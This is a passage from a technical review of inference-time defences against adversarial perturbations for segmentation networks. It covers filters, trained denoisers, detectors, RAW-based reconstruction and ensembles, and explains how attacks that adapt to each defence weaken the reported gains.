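The usual reason for assuming that the attacker knows about the filter comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a system should remain secure when everything about it except the key is public. Arnab and colleagues apply this principle to defences for neural networks. If the attacker in a test does not use knowledge of the defence, the test measures how well the defence works while it is secret, and it may not stay secret.

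The random numbers that a defence draws for each image give weaker protection than an encryption key. An attacker needs the exact key to read an encrypted message, but doesn't need to guess the exact random numbers, because a perturbation that works for most draws will probably work for the one that comes up.

Defenders can reasonably reply that some real attackers do not know the defence. Guo and colleagues point out that in most practical settings the attacker has no direct access to the model. They also cite Kerckhoffs, but to argue against defences such as adversarial training that assume a particular kind of attack. They later told Athalye and colleagues that quilting may be stronger when the attacker does not know the full details of the process. Dietrich and McShannon make a similar case for their ultrasound filters, which belong with the defences against black-box attackers.

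Arnab and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how much it helps to keep the choice of transformation secret. They tested the perturbations optimised for each transformation against the other three, as if the attacker had guessed wrong. The scores are mIoU on Pascal VOC at ε = 8.

| Defence in use | Attack built for JPEG | Attack built for blur | Attack built for HSV jitter | Attack built for grayscale |
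|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 19.7 | 30.9 | 17.2 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian blur | 31.6 | 18.4 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
| HSV jitter | 39.9 | 39.2 | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Grayscale | 50.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 13.6 |
| None | 11.6 | 14.4 | 12.0 | 24.4 |

Guessing the wrong defence can weaken an attack. When the attacker prepares for JPEG compression but the defence is grayscale conversion, the network scores 50.0, about twice the 25.2 it scores when the attacker prepares for no defence. Taken alone, this result would be a fair argument for keeping the defence secret.

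However, the attacker can choose which transformation to prepare for, and some choices work against almost any defence. The attack built for grayscale leaves at most 22.4 against any of the four transformations, and 24.4 with no defence. An attacker who knows only that the defender uses one of the four can therefore do nearly as well as one who knows which. Against JPEG, the attacks built for HSV jitter and grayscale do more damage than the one built for JPEG. This suggests that the straight-through gradient for JPEG was rough, and that the 19.7 in the adaptive test overstated how much JPEG preserves.

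Arnab and colleagues could not explain why some transformations produce such transferable attacks, and they left open whether one perturbation could defeat every transformation without the attacker modelling each one. A defender might still find a transformation different enough from these four that no attack on them works against it. To rely on it, the defender would have to be confident that no attacker will think of it or be able to learn about it by sending images to the system and studying its outputs.

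## 2019–2022: filters and trained denoisers in front of a fixed network

JPEG compression and blur weaken a perturbation only because they alter all fine detail. From 2019 researchers built preprocessing steps specifically to remove perturbations. Some trained a network to undo noise, while others measured what perturbations look like and designed a filter to match. Four groups tested such steps on segmentation networks without changing the networks' weights, and all four reported gains. Only two of them used an attack adapted in any way to the defence, and only one of those two did so on a segmentation network.

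### An autoencoder trained on random noise

The denoiser in *DAPAS*, by Seungju Cho and colleagues, is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Five convolutional layers each halve the resolution, and five more each double it. Skip connections carry detail from the compressing layers to the rebuilding layers of the same resolution. Cho and colleagues left out the connection from the input image because it would have carried noise straight to the output.

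They trained the autoencoder on the 1,464 training images of Pascal VOC, either clean or with random noise added, and used no adversarial examples. An attack changes pixel values slightly, so they expected random changes of similar size to prepare the autoencoder for many different attacks. On a 0–1 pixel scale, they tried Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.004, uniform noise of up to 0.035 in either direction, and "bimodal" noise clustered around +0.024 and −0.024. The bimodal noise imitates attacks such as FGSM, which add or subtract a fixed amount at each pixel.

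Placed in front of a pretrained DeepLab V3+, the autoencoder lowered mIoU on clean images from 78.4 to 76.4 when trained with Gaussian or uniform noise, and to 76.3 when trained with bimodal noise. The bimodal version did slightly better than the other two under attack. The table gives its scores and the recovery rates calculated from them.

| ε (0–1 scale) | One-step attack | With DAPAS | Recovery rate | Iterative attack | With DAPAS | Recovery rate |
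|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.9 | 69.8 | 69% | 50.9 | 69.8 | 69% |
| 0.002 | 44.6 | 64.9 | 60% | 34.5 | 64.8 | 69% |
| 0.004 | 40.2 | 58.6 | 48% | 24.9 | 61.7 | 69% |
| 0.008 | 37.6 | 52.0 | 35% | 19.0 | 59.7 | 69% |
| 0.016 | 37.1 | 46.7 | 23% | 15.3 | 58.3 | 68% |
| 0.032 | 38.0 | 43.4 | 13% | 10.3 | 53.9 | 64% |

The recovery rate hardly changes with the perturbation budget under the iterative attack, but under the one-step attack it falls steadily as the budget grows, and at ε = 0.032 the autoencoder raises mIoU only from 38.0 to 43.4. Cho and colleagues note the difference but do not explain it.

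The likely reason is that the two attacks make changes of very different sizes at the same nominal ε. On the 0–255 scale, ε = 0.032 is about 8, and FGSM changes almost every colour value by that full amount. The iterative attack moves in steps of 0.25, and its rule for the number of steps gives about 10 at this budget, so no value can change by more than about 2.5. (At ε = 0.001 the rule gives a single step of 0.25. This makes the two attacks practically the same, and their scores are indeed identical.)

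Most of the gap disappears when the perturbations compared are of similar actual size. The defended network scores 52.0 under a one-step attack that changes values by 2, and 53.9 under an iterative attack that changes them by up to 2.5. At a size of about 1, the scores are 58.6 and 59.7 respectively. The autoencoder's success therefore seems to depend mainly on the perturbation's size, and much less on which attack produced it.

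The one-step attack also lowers the undefended network's accuracy no more at ε = 0.032 than at 0.008. The gradient describes the loss only near the original image, so a longer step in the same direction overshoots. At 0.032, the largest budget, the autoencoder therefore has to remove four times as much perturbation as at 0.008, although there is no more lost accuracy to recover.

So Cho and colleagues never tested an iterative attack that used its whole budget. The closest evidence for perturbations of that size is the 13% recovery rate against the one-step attack.

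They also did not compute any attack through the autoencoder. An attacker who has both networks can treat them as one deeper network and run ordinary PGD on it, because the autoencoder has a gradient at every layer and uses no random numbers at inference.

Results for a similar denoiser on classifiers suggest that an attack using the denoiser's gradient would remove most of its protection. ComDefend is an autoencoder that compresses and rebuilds images before classification. In tests for *All You Need is RAW*, a classifier with ComDefend kept 48.4% accuracy on ImageNet under a defence-unaware PGD attack at ε = 4/255. When the attack also used ComDefend's gradient, accuracy fell to 0.8%.

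### A filter fitted to the spectrum of perturbations

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, began by measuring the perturbations with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies describe broad areas of light and colour, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture. The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude of its wave.

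The Wiener filter, a standard tool of signal processing from the 1940s, multiplies each frequency by a gain G between 0 and 1. Let X be the clean image's coefficient at some frequency and R the perturbation's. The attacked image has X + R there, and the filter turns this into G(X + R). If the image and the perturbation are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

$$E(G) = (1-G)^2\,|X|^2 + G^2\,|R|^2$$

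The first term is the part of the image that the filter removes, and the second is the part of the perturbation that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives the best compromise:

$$G = \frac{|X|^2}{|X|^2+|R|^2} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{1+\mathrm{SNR}}, \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{|X|^2}{|R|^2}$$

Suppose the image has power 100 at some frequency and the perturbation has power 25. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is 4 and G is 0.8. The error after filtering is 0.04 × 100 + 0.64 × 25 = 20, compared with 25 without the filter. If the image power is only 1, G is about 0.04 and the error drops from 25 to about 1. The filter is most useful when the perturbation is strong at frequencies where the image has little power.

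A defender knows neither X nor R for a new image, so Kapoor and colleagues attacked all 2,975 Cityscapes training images, calculated G for each image at every frequency, and averaged the results. For a "combined" filter, they also averaged over several attacks. The filter applies these fixed gains to every new image, which works only if perturbations fall at much the same frequencies across images and attacks.

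They found that attacks on a given network leave largely the same pattern in the image's spectrum. On ICNet, a fast network for street scenes, every attacked image had a regular grid of bright points in its spectrum that the clean image lacked. The grid changed little as ε varied from 5 to 20 (on the 0–255 scale) or the number of steps from 10 to 50. It also appeared under attacks with different aims, such as making one class vanish or degrading the output in general. On FCN, an older architecture, the pattern was box-shaped but also similar across images and attacks.

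Kapoor and colleagues traced the grid to the network's interpolation layers. ICNet processes an image at three resolutions and resizes its data by bilinear interpolation in six places, and the attacker's gradient passes backwards through all six. The crudest form of resizing halves an image by keeping every second pixel. Only those pixels receive a gradient through that layer, so the perturbation acquires a pattern that repeats every two pixels. A repeating pattern appears in the spectrum as a peak at a fixed frequency, and several resizing steps produce several peaks, which is why a grid forms. Smoother interpolation spreads the gradient over neighbouring pixels. When Kapoor and colleagues used more advanced interpolation methods in ICNet, the grid became fainter.

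The filter is therefore more specific to the network than to the attack. This helps a defender who knows the network but cannot predict the attack. The filter may help less against a transfer attack, since a perturbation computed on a different architecture would presumably carry that architecture's pattern.

On Cityscapes, ICNet scored 67.3 mIoU on clean images and FCN 48.5. The combined filter raised the average score under L∞ attacks by about 6 points on ICNet and 3 on FCN, and lowered the score on clean images by 0.5 points. A filter fitted only to momentum FGSM, an iterative attack that accumulates gradients from earlier steps, raised the attacked scores more, by 8 and 3.4 points, although most of the attacks in the test were not used to fit it.

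The comparison included five older filters. Only non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, came close to the Wiener filter. It gained 5.8 points on ICNet but only 0.6 on FCN. JPEG, JPEG2000, a 3 × 3 median blur and a reduction to 5 bits per colour value helped only marginally. The Wiener filter presumably did better partly because Kapoor and colleagues had fitted it to perturbations crafted against the network under test, while the other filters were generic.

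A filtered image's closeness to the clean image was a poor predictor of segmentation accuracy. On ICNet, the combined filter reduced the mean squared error more than the single-attack filter did (by 20 versus 13), but the single-attack filter raised mIoU more.

### The adaptive test of the Wiener filter

Of the four groups, only Kapoor and colleagues tested a defended segmentation network against an attack designed to account for the defence. They ran 20 steps of momentum FGSM on ICNet at ε = 10, using BPDA to replace the defence's gradient with an approximation. The combined Wiener filter outperformed every other single method, and applying non-local means after it improved the results further.

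The chart of mIoU improvements ranks the defences under one attack on one network. A ranking is weak evidence of robustness, because a defence can outperform JPEG compression and median blur against an adaptive attacker while the network still loses most of its accuracy.

BPDA is also an odd choice here, because the Wiener filter has an exact gradient. Apart from any rounding of its output, the filter consists of a Fourier transform $\mathcal{F}$, a multiplication by fixed numbers and the inverse transform, all of which are linear. If $\hat{x}$ is the filtered image, the gradient for the whole system is

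$$\nabla_x L = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(G \odot \mathcal{F}(\nabla_{\hat{x}} L)\big)$$

where ⊙ multiplies frequency by frequency. In other words, the attacker takes the network's gradient at the filtered image and runs it through the same filter. If the BPDA stand-in was the identity function, the usual choice, the attack used a rougher gradient than the attacker could have had at no extra cost. Twenty steps are also few compared with the 300 that Croce and colleagues needed for a reliable attack on segmentation.

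An attacker has to put in a perturbation of R/G to get R through the filter at a frequency where the gain is G. The perturbation must be 1.25 times as large at G = 0.8, and 25 times as large at G = 0.04. An attacker who knows the filter will therefore avoid the frequencies it suppresses and use those where the image is strong, because the filter has to let these through. Restricting the attack this way may have some value, but nobody has measured how much accuracy it preserves under an exact-gradient attack.

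### Are perturbations mostly high-frequency?

Many denoisers assume that adversarial perturbations lie in an image's fine detail. *Trans-defense* (2025) uses the wavelet transform to split an image into a smaller, smoother copy and three bands of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. Most of the perturbation was in the detail bands. Deleting those bands lowers accuracy on clean images, because networks rely on fine detail too, so the paper's denoising network combines the wavelet bands with the ordinary image.

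Attacks can also use lower frequencies. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) restricted an attack on 3D scans to chosen frequency ranges. The attack, VAFA, transfers well from one network to another, and most of its effect came from its low-frequency components. Attacks computed directly on pixel values transferred poorly. Transfer attacks are among the more realistic threats, and a filter for fine detail would miss most of what makes this one work. The thyroid study by Dietrich and McShannon is consistent with this, as their blur and median filter brought no significant gain against the attack on middle frequencies.

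Attacks that visibly alter part of a scene, such as with a printed patch or patterned clothing, are harder for filters and denoisers to counter. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) observes that frequency-based denoisers usually filter only the high bands and assume a norm-bounded attack. Such a filter is unlikely to remove the large blocks of colour that patches and textures form.

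Common attacks thus seem to use high-frequency perturbations because they target undefended networks, where they do not need to avoid fine detail. A filter that relies on this pattern can work well against existing attacks and still be easy to bypass.

### Detecting and repairing attacked brain scans

A defence can also refuse to process a suspicious image. Park, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Robustification of Segmentation Models Against Adversarial Perturbations In Medical Imaging*, adapted MagNet, a 2017 defence for classifiers that combines a detector with a "reformer". The detector is a network trained to reproduce its input, using only clean examples. It should reproduce clean inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an attack:

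$$RE(x) = \|x - D(x)\|_2$$

Park and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejected at most 5% of clean validation images. Images that pass go to the reformer, another network trained to reproduce clean images, which is meant to make attacked images more like clean ones. The segmentation network then labels the reformer's output.

They replaced MagNet's small autoencoders with U-Net and DenseNet, architectures designed for segmentation, and gave its detector the image's Fourier spectrum instead of the image itself. Attacked scans had more power at high frequencies, and the regular lines in their spectra were blurred.

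The experiments used two-dimensional slices from 35 volumes in OASIS, a public collection of brain MRI scans. The attack on the three segmentation networks (SegNet, U-Net and DenseNet) was DAG, which lowers the score of the correct class at every pixel and raises that of a randomly chosen wrong one. The table shows how well each detector separated equal numbers of clean and attacked slices, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a random attacked slice has a higher reconstruction error than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%.

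| Detector | Input | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| MagNet's two autoencoders | Image | 55.1% and 56.4% |
| DenseNet | Image | 87.7% |
| U-Net | Image | 91.5% |
| DenseNet | Spectrum, not centred | 54.4% |
| U-Net | Spectrum, not centred | 53.2% |
| DenseNet | Spectrum, centred | 95.4% |
| U-Net | Spectrum, centred | 98.1% |

The most striking difference is between the centred and the uncentred spectrum. The usual Fourier algorithm puts the zero frequency, which represents average brightness, in one corner of its output and splits the other low frequencies, which have the largest coefficients, among all four corners. Centring moves them all to the middle by shifting the array by half its width and half its height, wrapping values around at the edges. Although this changes no coefficient, the U-Net detector performed near chance on the uncentred spectrum and almost perfectly on the centred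 one.

Rearranging the spectrum adds no information, so the explanation must lie in the detector. Convolution treats every position alike except at the borders, so a detector whose filters wrapped around the edges could work about equally well on either arrangement. Such networks normally pad the edges with zeros instead. In the uncentred spectrum, the largest coefficients lie next to this padding, far from neighbouring frequencies at the opposite edges. The detector probably reproduces these coefficients badly in both clean and attacked images, and these large errors mask the small high-frequency changes made by the attack. Repeating the test with wrap-around padding would check this explanation.

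If it is, the 53.2% reflects a detector that failed to learn, since its input contained the evidence of an attack. Images and spectra hold the same information because the Fourier transform is reversible, so the gap between 91.5% and 98.1% measures how easily a U-Net finds the evidence in each form.

### Dice scores after the reformer

Park and colleagues tested 16 combinations of detector and reformer. They show the Dice scores after defence as bar charts and give the differences as percentages in the text. With U-Net as the segmentation network, MagNet's original design gave a lower Dice score than no defence at all. A U-Net reformer scored about 17% higher than the autoencoder reformers. The best combination, a U-Net detector on the centred spectrum with a U-Net reformer, scored about 23% higher than one of the MagNet versions. It was also the best combination for SegNet and DenseNet.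 DenseNet reformers did poorly and failed to protect the U-Net segmentation network at all.

It is not obvious why the U-Net reformer works, because a network trained only to copy clean images, with skip connections that make copying easy, could also learn to copy the perturbation. Cho and colleagues avoided this by training on noisy images and leaving out the connection from the input. Perhaps the U-Net's copies are inexact enough to disturb a finely tuned perturbation, much as JPEG compression or a slight blur does.

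For the U-Net target, detectors on the centred spectrum gave Dice scores more than 7% higher than autoencoder detectors did with the same kinds of reformer. A detector doesn't repair an image, so it can change the average score only by changing which images count towards it. Park and colleagues do not explain how they scored rejected images. If they left them out, a better detector raises the average by removing the worst cases, and the result is not comparable with the score of an undefended network that has to segment every image. Rejecting a scan may well be the right response in a hospital, but a person then has to outline the tumour or organ by hand. A fair evaluation would report both the Dice score on accepted scans and the share of scans rejected.

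All the attacks targeted only the segmentation networks. Every part of the system, including the Fourier transform, has a usable gradient, so an adaptive attacker could compute the gradient through the reformer and add the detector's reconstruction error to the loss as a penalty to avoid having the perturbed scan flagged. The AUC of 98.1% therefore applies to an attacker who makes no effort to avoid detection.

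### Rebuilding the image through camera data

In *All You Need is RAW*, which first appeared in 2021, Yuxuan Zhang, Bo Dong and Felix Heide used what happens inside a camera. A camera sensor measures only one colour at each pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. These measurements are called RAW data. The camera's processing pipeline fills in the missing colours, then adjusts colour balance, contrast and brightness. The defence converts a possibly attacked image back into RAW data and develops it again, using three operators:

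- F, a small neural network, estimates the RAW data from the finished image.
- G, a larger neural network, turns RAW data into a finished image. It works at five resolutions, so that the overall scene can guide local corrections.
- S does the same job as G with conventional camera algorithms, which have no useful gradient.

The image that reaches the segmentation network is a weighted sum of the two developed versions:

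$$I' = \omega\, G(F(I)) + (1-\omega)\, S(F(I)), \qquad \omega = 0.7$$

Zhang and colleagues intended G to suppress adversarial patterns and S to preserve fine detail. They trained F and G on 20,000 pairs of RAW and finished photographs from a phone and a professional camera. They included images with Gaussian noise in F's training, but no adversarial examples.

The segmentation experiments attacked DeepLabV3 on COCO and ADE20K, two datasets of everyday scenes. All the attacks were designed without knowledge of the defence. The table gives mIoU at ε = 4/255. HGD is a trained denoiser originally built for classifiers, and pixel deflection moves pixel values around locally before wavelet denoising.

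| Defence | COCO, PGD | COCO, DAG | ADE20K, PGD | ADE20K, DAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| Total variation minimisation | 42.2 | 25.6 | 21.1 | 14.3 |
| HGD | 40.9 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 19.8 |
| Pixel deflection | 42.3 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
| ComDefend | 41.1 | 23.4 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| RAW mapping | 49.6 | 37.9 | 36.2 | 22.5 |

RAW mapping came first in every test, though its lead over HGD under DAG on ADE20K was under 3 points. The comparison omits the undefended network's clean and attacked scores, so it can't be used to calculate a recovery rate. Zhang and colleagues also used Pascal VOC, but for object detection, where the network draws boxes around objects instead of labelling pixels. In that test, RAW mapping kept a mean average precision of 60.2 under PGD at 4/255, against 47.2 for the next best defence.

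Using real sensor data seems to matter, at least for classifiers against an attacker unaware of the defence. When Zhang and colleagues trained F and G on artificial RAW data made from finished images, accuracy on ImageNet under PGD at 4/255 fell from 66.2% to 47.3%. Accuracy also fell progressively when they replaced the RAW stage with later stages of the camera pipeline.

### Does a step without a gradient add security?

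Zhang and colleagues argue that the defence is harder to attack because S has no gradient. They tested this on ImageNet with a "super-white box" attack, which uses the gradients of the network and of F and G, the differentiable parts of the defence, but ignores S. The table compares this attack with the ordinary one, both using FGSM at ε = 2/255.

| Attack | G alone | G and S together |
|---|---|---|
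| Unaware of the defence | 65.4% | 66.0% |
| Uses the gradients of F and G | 12.0% | 62.9% |

In the first row, where the attacker is unaware of the defence, adding S improves accuracy by less than a point, so S removes hardly any more of the perturbation than G does. S has a large effect only when the attacker needs a gradient, which suggests gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues instead read the second row as proof that S helps.

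The BPDA test supports this reading. When the attack approximated the missing gradient instead of ignoring it, the same defence's accuracy fell to 14.3%. The 100-step PGD version of the super-white-box attack had left 64.0% accuracy at ε = 4/255. The budgets may not match exactly, but the accuracy was much lower under BPDA, so most of the apparent robustness came from how the attacker handled S.

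Still, 14.3% is more than the other defences kept. Total variation minimisation kept 6.4%, random resizing 2.7%, pixel deflection 1.9%, and JPEG, HGD and ComDefend 0.1% or less. But an attacker could probably do better than a generic stand-in for the missing derivative of S by using the derivative of G, which performs the same conversion and has a gradient throughout. Zhang and colleagues do not describe such an attack.

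The modified version instead makes the defence random. It repeats the whole conversion a random number of times, up to 20, and adds Gaussian noise to both the finished image and the RAW data each time. This raised accuracy under BPDA to 38.9% but lowered it under the other attacks, for example from 66.2% to 59.0% under PGD at 4/255. The paper's main table lists the 38.9% alongside the unmodified version's higher scores under the other attacks, although a defender can only run one version at a time.

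The 38.9% figure is probably too high as well, because the test's description includes no averaging over random draws (EOT). Guo and colleagues' defences also combined randomness with a missing gradient, and they failed against an attack that used both EOT and BPDA.

None of these adaptive tests involved segmentation. The COCO and ADE20K scores were all measured against an attacker who ignores the defence, so there is no measurement of how well the RAW mapping protects a segmentation network when the attacker accounts for it.

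### Newer denoisers, smaller but tested the same way

Many recent purification methods use diffusion models, which are often larger than the network they protect. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) instead built a denoiser with about 50,000 parameters for a segmentation network with 4 million. LiDAR scanners measure distances with lasers, and many systems arrange the measurements as an image in which each pixel holds a distance.

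Their denoiser, DU-AP, starts from an optimisation problem. Given an attacked range image $Y_n$, it looks for a clean image $Y_r$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|Y_n - Y_r\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(Y_r) + \mu\, \|\nabla_h Y_r\|^2$$

The first term keeps the result close to the input. The last penalises abrupt horizontal changes, since neighbouring measurements usually come from the same surface. The middle term covers other regularities of range images, which the denoiser learns from data. A conventional solver would alternate between the terms for many rounds. Gkillas and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at five and trained them together as a neural network, with a small convolutional denoiser in each.

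The attack was a form of PGD on the range image. The table gives IoU on two public datasets and recovery rates calculated from those scores.

| Dataset | ε | Clean | Attacked | With DU-AP | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticPOSS | 3 | 0.527 | 0.398 | 0.471 | 57% |
| SemanticPOSS | 9 | 0.527 | 0.344 | 0.451 | 58% |
| SemanticKITTI | 3 | 0.647 | 0.501 | 0.609 | 74% |
| SemanticKITTI | 9 | 0.647 | 0.417 | 0.575 | 69% |

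Gkillas and colleagues state that DU-AP restores more than 60% of the lost IoU at every budget, which is true of SemanticKITTI but not quite of SemanticPOSS. On average, DU-AP did slightly better than ATOP, a 5-million-parameter purifier based on a generative adversarial network, and better than adversarial retraining. An important exception is cars on SemanticPOSS at ε = 6, where the attack reduced IoU from 0.787 to 0.417. DU-AP brought it back to 0.547, while adversarial retraining achieved 0.671.

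On a test vehicle, DU-AP also raised IoU from 0.325 to 0.401 at ε = 3. The drive had no true labels, so the reference was the network's own predictions on clean data. The clean score is therefore 1, and the recovery rate is only 11%. The segmentation network had never trained on data from this scanner, which probably explains much of the difference.

These recovery rates on the public datasets are close to those of DAPAS six years earlier, but the data and attacks differ, so the comparison is not strict. The clearest advance is in size and speed. The test has the same gap, since Gkillas and colleagues report no attack computed through DU-AP, although it has a gradient at every layer.

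Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead build the filter into the network in *Layer-wise Noise Guided Selective Wavelet Reconstruction for Robust Medical Image Segmentation*. They split each scan into wavelet bands, delete the diagonal detail, weaken the horizontal and vertical detail by learned amounts, and rebuild the image. The network receives the sum of features from the filtered and original images, so it keeps some fine detail. They report that scores fell less under attack and were slightly better on clean CT and ultrasound images. This is not an inference-time defence, because the network has to learn to use the filtered features. However, it avoids the main weakness of the tests above because a white-box attack on the network also targets the filter, just as it targets the defence in an adversarially trained network.

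There is much less evidence on large general-purpose models that segment whatever object a user indicates. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which presents an attack on Meta's SAM 2, notes that no defence designed for that model existed, so it tests distortions such as blur and occlusion. Stronger distortions lowered the score on clean images but hardly changed the score on attacked ones. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports the same for SAM 3 and SAM 3.1. Increasing amounts of simulated spatter or colour saturation lowered clean mIoU from about 70 to 40, while attacked images stayed below 15. Spatter and saturation are not designed to remove the perturbation, so these tests do not show whether a trained denoiser would do better.

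## 2019–2024: voting across networks or image copies, and stricter testing

When a filter or denoiser is used, one prediction from one network still determines each pixel's label. Ensembles combine predictions from several networks or from several altered copies of the image. From 2019, researchers tested both kinds of ensemble as defences. Over the same period, others developed much stronger attacks on segmentation networks and re-tested published defences, and many of the reported gains disappeared.

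### Averaging probabilities and counting votes

There are two common ways to combine predictions. Probability averaging takes the mean of each class's probability across predictors at each pixel and picks the class with the highest mean. In majority voting, each predictor casts one vote per pixel for its most probable class, and the class with the most votes is chosen.

Averaging and majority voting can disagree. Suppose three predictors give a pixel probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 of being road, with the remaining probability assigned to pavement. The mean for road is 0.43, so averaging picks pavement, while the vote is two to one for road. If the third predictor is the one under attack, its confident error outweighs the other two predictions in an average but not in a vote. The rule in multi-scale Deeplab v2, which keeps the most confident prediction, is even more vulnerable because one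 confident error can decide the pixel.

A tiny change to the image usually changes no vote, so a vote has no useful gradient. This gives little protection, because an attacker can increase the summed loss of all the predictors instead.

Voting does not always help, even on clean images. *Tokenizing Semantic Segmentation with Run Length Encoding* (2026) describes a model that labels overlapping patches, so that several patches cover each pixel. Majority voting, the best of the combination rules tried, gave slightly worse masks than keeping the label from the last patch.

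### Errors that coincide

Voting works well when the voters make different mistakes. Take five voters, each wrong on 30% of pixels. If their errors are independent, at least three are wrong together with probability

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.3^{\,j}\, 0.7^{\,5-j} \approx 0.16$$

so the vote fails on at most 16% of pixels. (With more than two classes it can do better, because the wrong votes may be split.) If all five fail on the same pixels, the vote is wrong on 30%, and the other four networks have added nothing but cost.

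Majority voting lowers accuracy when most voters are usually wrong. With two classes and five independent voters that are each wrong 70% of the time, the majority is wrong 84% of the time. A strong attack makes an undefended segmentation network misclassify almost every pixel, so voting can help only if the attack fails on most of the voters.

Networks tend to share errors even without an attacker. In at least some vision tasks, their errors remain correlated across different architectures and training data. An attacker can greatly strengthen this correlation by computing one perturbation on the sum of the networks' losses, which favours perturbations that fool all the networks at once.

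The same reasoning applies to combinations of defences. He, Wei and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that combining several weak defences does not necessarily make a strong one. The attacker has more defences to defeat, but a single perturbation may defeat them all, just as one perturbation worked at all three scales of Deeplab v2.

### Redundant networks for driving

Bär, Hüger and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Redundant Teacher-Student Frameworks for Semantic Segmentation*, tried to design a group of networks that would make different errors. They combined a fixed teacher, a fixed student and a second student that keeps adapting while the vehicle drives. An "inverse feature matching" loss trains the adapting student to differ from another network in the group. On Cityscapes, this raised the mIoU ratio under attacks computed on the fixed student from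 about 35% to about 80%.

Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Semantic Segmentation by Redundant Networks With a Layer-Specific Loss Contribution*, added a majority vote that detects and corrects errors. Their layer-specific loss improved the adapting student by more than 20 points of mIoU over previous work. Under the strongest attacks, the whole system raised mIoU from 1–2 to about 50, compared with about 75.7 on clean images, which is a recovery rate of about 65%.

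The result is limited as evidence of security because, by their own description, the correction almost always matched the best network not under attack, so the attacks left at least one network untargeted. That network presumably scored about 50 itself, either because the perturbation partly transferred to it or because it was less accurate to begin with.

Halmosi and colleagues point out that an attacker can craft an image that misleads several models at once, and that Bär and colleagues accept this. The adapting student is harder to attack because its current weights exist only in the vehicle. But an attacker who knows the method could train several such students and attack them together, much as an attack on 21 random placements of an image worked on placements it had never sampled. The adapting student is also a borderline case of an inference-time defence, since its weights change during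 use.

### One classifier, several copies of the image

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) studied a kind of ensemble that needs only one trained network. They gave the network the original image together with flipped and cropped copies, then averaged the scores. All their experiments used image classifiers, not segmentation models.

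They chose the flips and crops once and kept them fixed, so the whole system was deterministic and had an exact gradient, which made it easy to attack fairly. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks on classifiers, and counted an image as correct only if the system withstood all four. The table gives some of the results, with accuracy in percent. All but the first two networks had adversarial training.

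| Base network | Dataset | ε | Under attack, alone | Under attack, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 16.2 | 29.8 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2/255 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| HYDRA | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.6 | 60.4 |
| Gowal et al. | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| AWP | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 29.2 | 30.0 |
| Feature Denoising | ImageNet | 16/255 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

Every base network became more accurate under attack. The largest gain, 13.6 points, was for an undefended network facing a very small perturbation, but this recovered only 18% of the accuracy lost to the attack. The seven adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 gained 2.0 points on average, and the three on CIFAR-100 gained 1.3. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

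The gains also depended on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks gained 1 to 3 points against each of the three gradient-based attacks, but only 0.2 to 1.0 against Square, a query attack. Part of the improvement may therefore come from making the gradients harder to follow. Pérez and colleagues also report the best set of copies for each network, which probably overstates the gains slightly.

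Still, a gain of a point or two under an attack on the whole system is better evidence of robustness than a gain of 30 points against an attacker unaware of the defence. It is also similar to the modest benefit that Arnab and colleagues found for multi-scale segmentation under a joint attack. A later variant, the consistency-weighted ensemble for ultrasound images, has so far been tested only against attacks that don't take it into account.

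### Nine defences that adapt to each image

By 2022 many defences for classifiers were doing more at inference than filtering or averaging. They solved a small optimisation problem for every image. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, re-tested nine of them. ("Adaptive" here describes the defence, which adjusts itself to the input, and not the attack.)

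They distinguish input purification, which changes the image before the network processes it, from model adaptation, which changes the network's weights or internal activations. Either can use four building blocks: an iterative algorithm (used by all nine defences), an auxiliary network (seven), random numbers (three) and external data (one, which used images).

The table compares each defence with the same base network without it. The figures are accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except that the second row uses 2/255. The last column gives inference time as a multiple of the base network's.

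| What the defence does at inference | Original attack | Re-test | Base network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through a differential-equation layer | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects the activations of each layer | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Changes the image to raise confidence in the predicted class | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
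| Changes the image until altered copies get similar predictions | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Purifies the image using a learned objective | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
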